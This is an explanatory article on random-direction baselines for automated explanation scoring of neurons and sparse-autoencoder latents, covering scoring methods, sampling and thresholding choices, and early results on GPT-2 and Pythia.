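# Random-direction baselines in automated explanation scoring of neural network features

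## What does an explanation score measure, and why compare it with a random direction?

Automated explanation scoring tests written descriptions of the parts of a neural network. A language model writes a short description of what a part responds to, for example "references to court cases". The same model or another one then uses that description to predict how strongly the part will respond to other text. The better the predictions match the real responses, the higher the score.

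Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They wanted to automate a job that people had been doing by hand but that was too large for any team to finish that way. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2. Later researchers have applied the method mostly to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many more parts than it has neurons.

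A random-direction baseline is a control for this method. Researchers choose a random direction in the space of the network's internal activity, put it through the same description and prediction steps, and record its score. Because the direction was not trained to represent anything, its score indicates how high a part can score without learned content of its own.

### Neurons, directions and latents

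A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Even in Pythia-70M, a small model, the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output) has 512 numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a layer produces just three: (2, 1, 3) at the token "court" and (1, 2, 0) at the token "the".

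A neuron is one coordinate of the vector. The third neuron in this example has activation 3 at "court" and 0 at "the". In work on language models, "neuron" usually means a coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP block, the part of each model layer that processes every token's vector separately.

A direction is a vector in the same space, and its activation at a token is its dot product with the activation vector, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has activation 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 at "court" and 0.6 at "the". A neuron is a special case of a direction; the third neuron, for example, is (0, 0, 1). A random direction's activation is computed the same way, but its entries are drawn from a probability distribution. A draw of (−0.48, 0.60, 0.64) would have activation 1.56 at "court" and 0.72 at "the".

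Researchers study directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, and that this works because only a few features are present at any one token. If so, the useful directions don't line up with individual neurons, and researchers have to search for them.

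The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding them. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a few active hidden units. Each hidden unit is a latent, and each latent has two directions. Its encoder direction **w** decides when it is active:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. The latent's decoder direction **d** is the vector it adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. The autoencoder approximates **x** by a fixed bias plus the sum of *f*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ over all latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their autoencoders to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus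 a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty keeps most latents at zero most of the time. They also forced each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same, whereas Bricken and colleagues let the two differ.

Suppose a latent in the same example has encoder direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and offset −3. Its activation at "court" is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. At "the", the sum is 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so ReLU sets the activation to 0.

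| Unit | Activation at "court" | Activation at "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 3 | 0 |
| Direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Latent with that encoder direction, offset −3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Random direction (−0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 1.56 | 0.72 |

The latent is inactive on "the" because it has a threshold, which a direction alone lacks. This difference matters a lot when comparing their scores, and the next section explains how researchers handle it.

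Explanation scoring works the same way wherever a unit comes from. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit broadly enough to include any function that turns the network's input into a single number. Neurons, latents and directions all qualify, including random directions, so a random direction can be scored and compared with the others.

### Explain, then score

Cunningham and colleagues used a typical procedure, adapted from Bills and colleagues. They ran the network over 64-token fragments from the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. They recorded the unit's activation at every token and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10. They then took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, gave five of them to the explainer, GPT-4, with the rescaled activation for each token, and asked it to suggest when the unit fires.

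The scorer, GPT-3.5, then received the explanation and ten fragments that had not been used to write it. Five contained high activations and five were drawn at random from the text, a mixture known as top-and-random scoring. GPT-3.5 had to predict the unit's activation at each token from the explanation alone. Using new fragments matters because an explanation that merely lists the contents of the five it was based on will help little with the other ten.

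The explainer receives the passages with the highest activations because Bills and colleagues found them more effective for writing explanations than random passages, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class. Researchers differ on which passages to give the explainer and which language models to use, but nearly all of them collect passages, write an explanation, use it to predict activations on other passages, and then compare the predictions with the actual activations.

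They also differ on what the scorer predicts, and three versions recur throughout the literature.

**Simulation** is the original version. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true ones *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

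A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the unit, and 0 means no linear relation.

In **detection**, the scorer receives the explanation and a batch of whole passages, and has to pick out the passages in which the unit is active. It does not have to predict the unit's activation on each token.

**Fuzzing**, unlike detection, tests location within a passage. The scorer sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the unit is active on those tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) proposed both detection and fuzzing, partly because they cost far less to run than simulation.

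To illustrate the simulation score, suppose a unit's true activations on the words of "The court ruled on appeal" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. Given the explanation "words for courts of law", the scorer might predict 10 at "court" and 0 elsewhere, for a correlation of 0.97. Given "legal words", it might predict 10 at "court", "ruled" and "appeal" and 0 elsewhere, for a correlation of 0.53. The second explanation is wrong about "ruled" and overestimates "appeal", but its score is more than half of the maximum. We can't tell from the formula alone whether 0.53 is a good score.

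### What people want to conclude from a high score

When an explanation predicts a unit well, people would like to conclude that the unit represents the concept in the explanation and that the network uses that concept. They also use scores to rank whole methods. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a detection-type score among its measures, on the assumption that an autoencoder with better-explained latents divides up the network's activity better.

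Simulation, detection and fuzzing test whether an explanation matches when a feature is active, but they don't test what the feature causes. OpenAI's original announcement warned that an explanation describes a correlation between text and activation and leaves out the neuron's downstream effects. A neuron that activates on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the same explanation would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates an observational test (is the neuron active on all and only the text that refers to the concept?) from an intervention test (does the concept act on the network's output through this neuron?). Bricken and colleagues ask for accounts of both when a feature is active and what effects it has, and for the two to agree.

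The other gap exists even if we set aside the question of cause. A score means little unless we know what a unit with no learned content would score, and there are good reasons to expect that such a unit would score above zero.

A random direction could earn a respectable score without anyone having discovered a concept in it. Every direction has some passages on which its activation is highest, and the top 20 of 50,000 fragments are an extreme selection, so the explainer always has material to work with. A random direction's activation is also a fixed function of the activation vector, which contains a lot of information about the text, so the activation is far from random noise. If a network produces similar vectors at every occurrence of "court", any direction will have similar activations at each one, and a direction that is high at one occurrence will tend to be high at the others. An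 explainer could notice this pattern, and a scorer could use it to predict where the activation is high.

Researchers studying image networks faced this worry a decade before language models could write explanations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random direction, and reported that the two sets looked about equally meaningful. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested two rival hypotheses. The first was that interpretable concepts lie along most directions in the space, so finding one in a single unit is nothing special. The second was that such alignments are unusual, and single units show them because training has settled on a special set of axes. The study rotated the space at random and counted how many concepts still matched a unit. The count should fall if the second hypothesis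 is correct.

An explanation score also depends on the whole procedure that produces it, not just on the unit. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that the usual methods depend on how the explanation is generated, and that they assume an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits into a few words. A weak explainer lowers the score of a clear unit, and a stronger scorer may raise every unit's score. So if one laboratory reports an average of 0.4 and another reports 0.5, the difference may not reflect how interpretable their units are.

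### The margin over random

The random-direction baseline addresses the missing reference point and much of this complication together. Researchers take the same layer of the same network and the same explainer, scorer and rules for choosing passages, and replace only the unit. The margin over random is the difference between the two average scores:

$$\text{margin} = \bar S_{\text{units}} - \bar S_{\text{random directions}}$$

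Suppose one group reports an average simulation score of 0.40 for its autoencoder latents and 0.15 for random directions, while another group with a stronger scorer reports 0.50 and 0.42 (these numbers are invented). The second group's latents score higher, but their margin over random directions is only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the first group. Random directions, which don't require training an autoencoder, already reach most of the second group's score.

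A random direction's score is a different reference point from chance, which is the score a useless explanation would get. A scorer that guesses between equal numbers of active and inactive passages will be right half the time, and one whose predicted activations are unrelated to the unit's will have a correlation near zero. A random direction may have quite a useful explanation, for the reasons above, so its score can be well above chance.

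A small margin can also mean different things. The units may be no better than arbitrary directions, or they may be better in a way the score doesn't capture. Because the margin is an average over a set of units, it could come from every unit scoring slightly above the baseline, or from a few scoring far above it while the rest match it. The margin also depends on how the study defines "random", since researchers can draw directions from several distributions and have several ways to convert them into something comparable with a latent.

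### Three other controls

Papers on explanation scoring use "random" to mean several different things, and a reader who confuses them will compare largely unrelated numbers. Besides random directions, three controls are common.

The shuffled-explanation control pairs real units with explanations written for other units. Paulo and colleagues assign explanations to latents at random and score them as usual. EleutherAI, the research group behind their open-source pipeline, made the same comparison in an earlier write-up from 2024. This control tests whether the explanation contributes anything to the scorer's answers. If a latent scores as well with the wrong explanation as with its own, the scorer's answers must depend on something else, such as biases in how it guesses.

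Another baseline randomizes the model under study. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and scored the latents. Only the autoencoder has learned anything here, so a high score must come from the text or the architecture. A random-direction baseline instead scores arbitrary directions in a trained network.

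An autoencoder can also be only partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the trained network but froze either all the encoder directions or all the decoder directions at their random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. With a frozen encoder, for example, training can still adjust the thresholds and the decoder, but the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random.

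| Control | What is random | What is still learned | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The direction | The network | Explanations can predict arbitrary directions too |
| Shuffled explanation | The pairing of explanation and unit | The network and the unit | The scorer does not need the right explanation |
| Untrained network | The network's weights | The autoencoder | The text or the architecture is enough |
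| Frozen random parts | The encoder or decoder directions | The network and the rest of the autoencoder | Learning those directions adds little to the score |

Some controls fit partly into more than one of these rows. Paulo and colleagues also scored a TopK autoencoder with entirely random weights, in which only the *k* latents with the largest values at a token count as active. Its latents are in effect random directions, but they are sparse, like trained latents, because most are inactive at any given token. A plain random direction is not sparse, and this difference alone can lead to different scores.

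## How is a random direction turned into something that can be scored?

Researchers must choose which distribution to draw a random direction from and, because it lacks a latent's threshold, how much to modify it before scoring it. Both choices affect what a comparison with latents can show.

### Drawing the direction

The simplest approach is to sample uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes the standard method, which is to draw every entry independently from the same normal distribution and then divide the vector by its length. The entries need to be normal so that the resulting vectors favour no direction. Entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, for example, would favour the corners of a cube. The vector's length does not affect a simulation score, since doubling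 every activation leaves a correlation unchanged.

Activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, which uniform sampling doesn't account for. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* examined the covariance matrix (how each pair of coordinates varies together) of GPT-2's residual stream over about 10,000 text sequences. The variances followed a power law, with a few very large ones and many small ones. In covariance sampling, researchers account for this by drawing a vector from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, then dividing it by its length.

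Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, of which ten have variance 50 and ninety have variance 1. On average, a uniformly drawn direction has 10% of its squared length in the ten high-variance coordinates, while a direction drawn from the covariance has more than 80% there.

Experiments on "sensitive directions" in GPT-2 show how much this can matter. They add a vector to the network's activations and measure how much its next-token predictions change. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions far more than moving the same distance in a uniformly random direction, which looked like a defect in autoencoders. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison using a different random direction, the difference between two vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the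 mean and covariance of real activations.

The new directions changed the predictions more than uniform ones did, and the reconstruction errors no longer looked unusually harmful, although the comparison varied between layers. Latent directions from every autoencoder tested had more effect than uniform random directions, but whether they had more effect than the new directions depended on the type of autoencoder and how many of its latents were active at once. In a forum post about the same experiments, Daniel (2024) suggests that latents from sparser autoencoders may have a larger effect simply because they lie closer to the high-variance directions.

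Taking a difference removes the mean, which all activation vectors share. An earlier baseline instead subtracted the activation vector that the researchers were perturbing, so moving along the direction partly erased that vector. The difference between two independent draws from the same normal distribution is also normal, with mean zero and twice the covariance. Once rescaled to length 1, it has the same distribution as a direction from covariance sampling. Lee and Heimersheim also tried differences between pairs of real activation vectors. They expected real activations to be more clustered than a normal distribution, but the two kinds of difference had almost the same effect.

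These experiments measured effects on the network's output, so their lesson probably applies only partly to explanation scores. In the 100-coordinate example, a uniform direction has 10% of its squared length in the high-variance coordinates, but those coordinates supply about 85% of the variance in its activation because they vary much more than the others. Covariance sampling raises that share to nearly 100%. The two kinds of direction therefore differ less when researchers read activations along them than when researchers shift activations along them.

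Korznikov and colleagues tried both sampling schemes in their partly random autoencoders, and neither was consistently better. In one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, covariance sampling raised the share of variance reconstructed from 0.43 to 0.57 when the decoder directions were frozen, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 when the encoder directions were frozen, possibly because encoder directions drawn this way cluster around the few high-variance directions and pick up much the same information. The drop was much smaller at layer 19 and in another model, Llama-3-8B. In their main experiments, including explanation scoring, they used the better-performing scheme for each baseline, which was uniform sampling for frozen encoders, so their explanation scores don't compare the two schemes.

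### Removing negative activations

The scorer in the simulation procedure predicts whole numbers from 0 to 10, so it cannot predict a negative activation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the negative activations of random directions to zero, a step known as rectification, and did the same for the individual coordinates of the residual stream. After rectification, a direction and its opposite are two different units, and each is active only where the other is zero.

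A rectified direction is still active on a lot of text. It is active everywhere on one side of a plane through the origin, which is half of the space. In the autoencoders that Cunningham and colleagues trained, however, a latent's offset is in practice always negative, so the latent is active only beyond a plane some distance from the origin, where few activation vectors lie.

If a direction's activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero, moving the threshold away from zero has a large effect:

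| Threshold, in standard deviations | Share of tokens on which the direction is active | Expected active tokens in a 64-token fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rectification only) | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 16% | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.09 |

Random directions are active 50% of the time on average, but the rate for a single direction can be noticeably higher or lower. Activation vectors usually have a nonzero mean, and a direction that points partly along the mean will be active more than half the time. The opposite direction will be active correspondingly less, so the average over all directions is still 50%.

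Outlier coordinates make this worse. Elhage and colleagues found between 20 and 60 of them in a typical layer of a model with 1,280 coordinates, and cite earlier work in which outliers were up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. Suppose one coordinate is always 20 and the rest vary around zero with standard deviation 1. A random direction has an entry of about 1/√1280, or 0.028, at the outlier. This shifts its activation by about 0.56 standard deviations, so the direction is active on roughly 71% or 29% of tokens, depending on the entry's sign. Subtracting the mean activation vector before taking the dot product removes the shift.

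### Matching the sparsity of a latent

A latent could score better than a rectified random direction merely because it has a threshold, which would help any unit, learned or not. Weak activations along a direction come largely from unrelated features that overlap with it, and a threshold sets these activations to zero.

The most direct check is to give random directions a threshold as well. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 forum post that preceded the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, added a negative offset and a ReLU to random directions and to neurons. It also ran the reverse test, removing the offset from learned features so that only their directions remained. Adding an offset to random directions made no noticeable difference to their top-and-random scores.

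Another way is the TopK rule, which keeps only the *k* largest activations at each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders with this rule and notes that it removes small activations, so randomly chosen passages that activate a latent have more in common.

Under top-*k* selection, unlike a fixed threshold, whether a direction is active at a token depends on the activations of the other directions. Suppose *k* is 1 and the set contains two random directions, A and B. At one token their activations are 3.0 and 1.2, so B is set to zero. At the next they are 0.2 and 0.5, so B is active even though its activation has fallen, which could not happen with a fixed threshold. An explanation of B would have to predict both what B responds to and when A responds more strongly, so a random direction's score under top-*k* depends partly on the other directions in the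 set.

Cunningham and colleagues applied top-*k* selection to two standard methods for finding directions, to test whether sparsity explained their autoencoders' advantage. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activations are as far from a normal distribution as possible. They set *k* to the average number of latents active at once in an autoencoder that was on the same layer and had as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Top-*k* selection accounted for at most a small fraction of the gap between these methods and the autoencoder.

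This makes sparsity an unlikely explanation for most of the autoencoder's advantage over PCA and ICA. However, the control did not include a top-*k* version of random directions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between latents and random directions would remain. Sparsity would plausibly help random directions just as little, and the forum post's result suggests the same, but PCA and ICA derive their directions from the data, so they might respond differently.

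Matching the average number of active units doesn't match how often each unit is active. Some latents are active hundreds of times as often as others, but random directions thresholded at the same number of standard deviations will all be active about equally often if their activations are roughly normal. A closer match would pair each latent with a random direction and set that direction's threshold so that both are active on the same share of tokens. This would help separate the direction's effect on the score from any effect of frequency.

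### Bell curves and heavy tails

Even with equal activation frequencies, the activations of a random direction and a latent would usually have different distributions. Suppose, as the superposition hypothesis holds, that an activation vector **x** is a fixed vector **b** plus a sum of feature directions **v**ᵢ, each multiplied by the strength *f*ᵢ of that feature in the text. The activation of a random direction **r** is then

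$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

Since **r** has no special relation to any feature, every term in the sum is small. A sum of many small, independent terms approximately follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. If a latent's direction instead matches one of the features, that feature's term is much larger than the rest. The activation is then close to zero on most text and very large when the feature is present, which gives the distribution a heavy tail.

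Skew and kurtosis describe this difference. Skew is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and is zero for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same distance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. A feature that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 98. If such features are independent, the sum of 100 has a kurtosis of about 3.95, and the sum of 1,000 has a kurtosis of about 3.1.

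Applying a threshold does not remove the difference between random directions and latents. If a random direction's activations are normally distributed and the threshold is three standard deviations, the average active value is only about 0.28 standard deviations above the threshold. The highest activation in the 3.2 million tokens that Cunningham and colleagues searched for each unit would be around five standard deviations. A latent with a heavy tail can go far beyond that, so its strongest activations differ much more clearly from its weak ones.

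The bell curve is an approximation that becomes less accurate when a few contributions are much larger than the rest. The power law in GPT-2's activations suggests this happens in practice. Conjecture described the values in the residual stream as nearly normal with extreme outliers, but several readers replied that the tails in the published plots were too heavy for a normal distribution. One of them guessed that random directions would be closer to normal than the directions of individual neurons, but added that sums of heavy-tailed quantities approach a normal distribution very slowly.

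Elhage and colleagues found that the kurtosis of their model's activations was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution, after a random rotation. But they calculated kurtosis across the coordinates of one activation vector and then averaged over tokens, while explanation scoring depends on how one direction's activation varies from token to token. A random rotation spreads any single vector almost normally across the new coordinates, however unusual the distribution over tokens may be, so their result doesn't show whether a random direction's activations are close to normally distributed over tokens.

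To test whether heavy tails are associated with better scores, Cunningham and colleagues correlated each learned feature's top-and-random score with the shape of its activation distribution, using features from all layers of the residual stream. They report correlations of 0.19 with skew and 0.24 with kurtosis in the text, but 0.20 and 0.15 in the accompanying table. They don't explain the discrepancy. In the table, the correlations with the mean and the variance are −0.09 and 0.02.

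The relationship is weak on either set of figures. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.15 for about 2%, so heavy tails seem to be at most a small part of what makes one learned feature easier to explain than another. Cunningham and colleagues see the relationship as consistent with the central limit argument, and as a reason why ICA, which looks for directions with non-normal activations, did best among the alternatives to their autoencoders. The correlations cover only learned features, so they don't show how much of the gap between latents and random directions comes from the shape of the distribution.

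### Is a random direction really meaningless?

One objection to using this baseline at all is that a random direction in a trained network carries meaning, because it is a mixture of real features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a readout along one direction also picks up any other feature that overlaps with it. On this view, an explanation that captures part of the mixture deserves some credit, and subtracting the random direction's score from a latent's would penalise the latent because the network is full of meaningful information.

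But a random direction usually overlaps very little with any one feature. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in *n* dimensions the average squared entry is 1/*n*, and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√*n*. The overlap between a uniformly random direction and any given feature direction is typically the same size, because we can rotate the axes until the feature lies along one of them. The typical overlap is about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream and about 0.04 in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's.

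A random direction is also very unlikely to land near a feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B. Even if there were that many features, all with random directions, the closest would typically have an overlap of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an overlap of 0.8 or more with a particular feature is below 10⁻³²⁰.

A random direction's small overlaps with many features add up. Suppose 160 features of strength 1 are present at a token in Gemma-2-2B, in random directions relative to one another. Each contributes about 0.02 to the random direction's activation, with either sign, so the total typically has a magnitude of around √160 × 0.02, or 0.26. A direction that exactly matches one of those features would get 1 from that feature and about 0.26 of interference from the others. The random direction gets only the interference,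 and no single feature accounts for much of it.

People can find patterns in the sentences that most strongly activate a random direction. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons and random directions in BERT, a language model from Google, and collected the ten sentences with the highest activations for each. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

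Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere in the space. The patterns also depended on the source of the sentences. One neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs when drawn from Quora questions, but about historical events with dates when drawn from Wikipedia. Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

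These results support the objection's premise, but they also show why the baseline is useful. If randomly chosen sentences had been the only comparison, 80% against 14% would have looked like strong evidence that individual neurons represent concepts. The random directions show that almost any direction in BERT would have passed the same test. Someone who claims that a specific direction is special has to show that it does better than an arbitrary one, so any meaning that arbitrary directions carry is part of the chance level.

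The objection does succeed when the baseline is used to test the broader claim that the network's activations merely contain information people can describe in words. A high score for random directions supports that claim, so an untrained network would be a better control. The sampling scheme should also depend on the claim. Uniform directions test whether a latent is easier to explain than an arbitrary direction, while directions drawn using the activation covariance test whether it is easier to explain than other directions along which the activations vary a lot. The second is usually the fairer test of whether training found something specific, because a latent could pass the first just by lying along a high-variance direction.

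## What did the first simulation studies find for random directions, neurons and latents?

The comparison with random directions goes back to two projects from 2023, both on small models. In May, Bills and colleagues scored the neurons of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), then started from random directions and searched for ones that could be explained better. Later that year, Cunningham and colleagues scored random directions alongside autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M.

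### How OpenAI scored neurons

OpenAI scored the MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each. It used the original version of the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adapted, with the same 0-to-10 scale and correlation score. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and gave GPT-4 the five that activated each neuron most strongly.

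GPT-4 was also the scorer, which the early papers call the simulator. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, it predicted activations for ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random, so each score is based on about 640 tokens.

The calculation uses the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers. OpenAI's public interface returned these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so researchers outside OpenAI had to use a weaker simulator.

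Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against a second measure, ablation scoring, which tests whether an explanation captures a neuron's effect on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

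Here *m*(*x*) is the model's normal predictions for text *x*, *m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)) its predictions when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and *m*(*x*, *n* = μ) its predictions when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are, and is averaged over the tokens. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as fixing the neuron at its mean does.

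Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and they found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, partly to rule out explanations that help GPT-4 predict activations but make no sense to a human reader.

### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. In layer 10, where Bills and colleagues searched for better directions, neurons averaged 0.147. An explanation with that score accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Scores fell in later layers and fell sharply in larger models. Both declines would be expected if later layers and larger models represent more complicated things, but results on small models may therefore overstate how well the method works on larger ones.

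OpenAI did report over 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, but said most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, and audits a random 300 of them. The audit used sentences written to contain the concept in the explanation and sentences from a large corpus that activated the neuron. The neuron was active 64% of the time when the concept was present, and the text matched the explanation 50% of the time when the neuron was active. The average F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons.

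The audit counts any activation above zero as active, which is a strict test of explanations written from a neuron's highest activations. A weak activation on an unrelated word hardly affects a correlation but counts as a full error in the audit. Even so, the explanations with the highest simulation scores did no better in the audit than the others (correlation −0.1). The sample covered only scores between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

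Lee and colleagues rescored two samples of GPT-2 XL neurons, using GPT-3.5 as the simulator. One sample contained neurons drawn at random from every layer, and the other contained only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's published results. They also tried several new prompts, including a shorter one that shows the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations.

| Explainer and prompt | Randomly chosen neurons | Neurons OpenAI had scored above 0.35 |
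|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's prompt | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5, shorter prompt | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's prompt | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4, shorter prompt | 0.124 | 0.225 |

Lee and colleagues label the first sample "random", but it consists of randomly chosen neurons, not random directions. We therefore can't infer from its scores what an arbitrary direction would get.

The table shows how much a score depends on the procedure. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, changing the prompt raised the average score by 0.03 for random neurons and 0.05 for the selected ones. The standard errors are around 0.004, so these increases are unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-4, the prompt made no significant difference. If researchers took their neuron scores from one setup and their random-direction scores from another, a change in the prompt could create a gap of several hundredths even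 if the units did not differ.

The selected neurons also lost much of their advantage. All of them had originally scored above 0.35, but they averaged 0.228 with the same prompt and GPT-4 as the explainer. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. Selection probably explains some of it too, because neurons picked for a high score on a small sample of text include some that scored high by chance.

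OpenAI later found that it had computed the activations with the wrong implementation of GELU, the function that turns an MLP neuron's input into its activation. It reported the mistake in an August 2023 notice, which appears in a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In GPT-2 Small, half of the resulting errors were below 0.009 and 99.9% were below 0.174. Errors of this size should hardly affect the score of a neuron with large activations, but they could matter for one whose activations are always tiny.

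### Fitting a direction to its explanation

If neurons score poorly because they respond to several unrelated things, better explanations can only help so much. Bills and colleagues therefore looked for other directions that would be easier to explain. Their procedure, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations from the explanation, just as it would for a neuron.
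2. An optimiser adjusts the direction to increase the correlation between its activations and the simulated ones.

The adjusted direction then gets a new explanation, and the cycle repeats. This method changes the direction to fit the explanation, whereas OpenAI also improved scores for fixed neurons by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation.

In layer 10, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The directions' average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons.

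To see why fitting is so powerful, let **θ** be the direction, **x** the activation vector and *s* the simulated activation. The score is

$$r(\boldsymbol\theta) = \frac{\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\boldsymbol\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\boldsymbol\theta}}$$

where **c** lists the covariance of each neuron with the simulated activations, σₛ is the standard deviation of the simulated activations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors. If *s* stays fixed and Σ is invertible, the score is highest when **θ** is proportional to Σ⁻¹**c**. This is the direction that linear regression would find if we asked it to predict the simulated activations from the layer's neurons. So the second step amounts to training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a concept from a network's activations, with GPT-4's predictions as the labels.

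A fitted direction can score highly even when no single neuron does. Suppose a layer has 6,400 uncorrelated neurons, and each has a correlation of 0.01 with the simulated activations. No neuron would have a useful explanation, but the best direction, which combines all of them, would have a correlation of √(6,400 × 0.01²), or 0.8.

The same arithmetic shows how easily the procedure could overfit. On a sample of 10,000 tokens, predictions unrelated to the network would have chance correlations of around 0.01 with each neuron. A direction fitted to those predictions would score about 0.8 on the same tokens and about 0 on new ones. With fewer tokens than neurons, a fitted direction could usually match any set of predictions exactly. The score of 0.718 is therefore informative only if it was measured on text that the optimiser did not use.

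If it does, the low neuron scores are at least partly due to the neurons themselves, because GPT-4 can write and simulate explanations well enough to score 0.7 when the unit is suitable. The result also suggests that the layer contains information that people can describe briefly and that a linear readout can recover.

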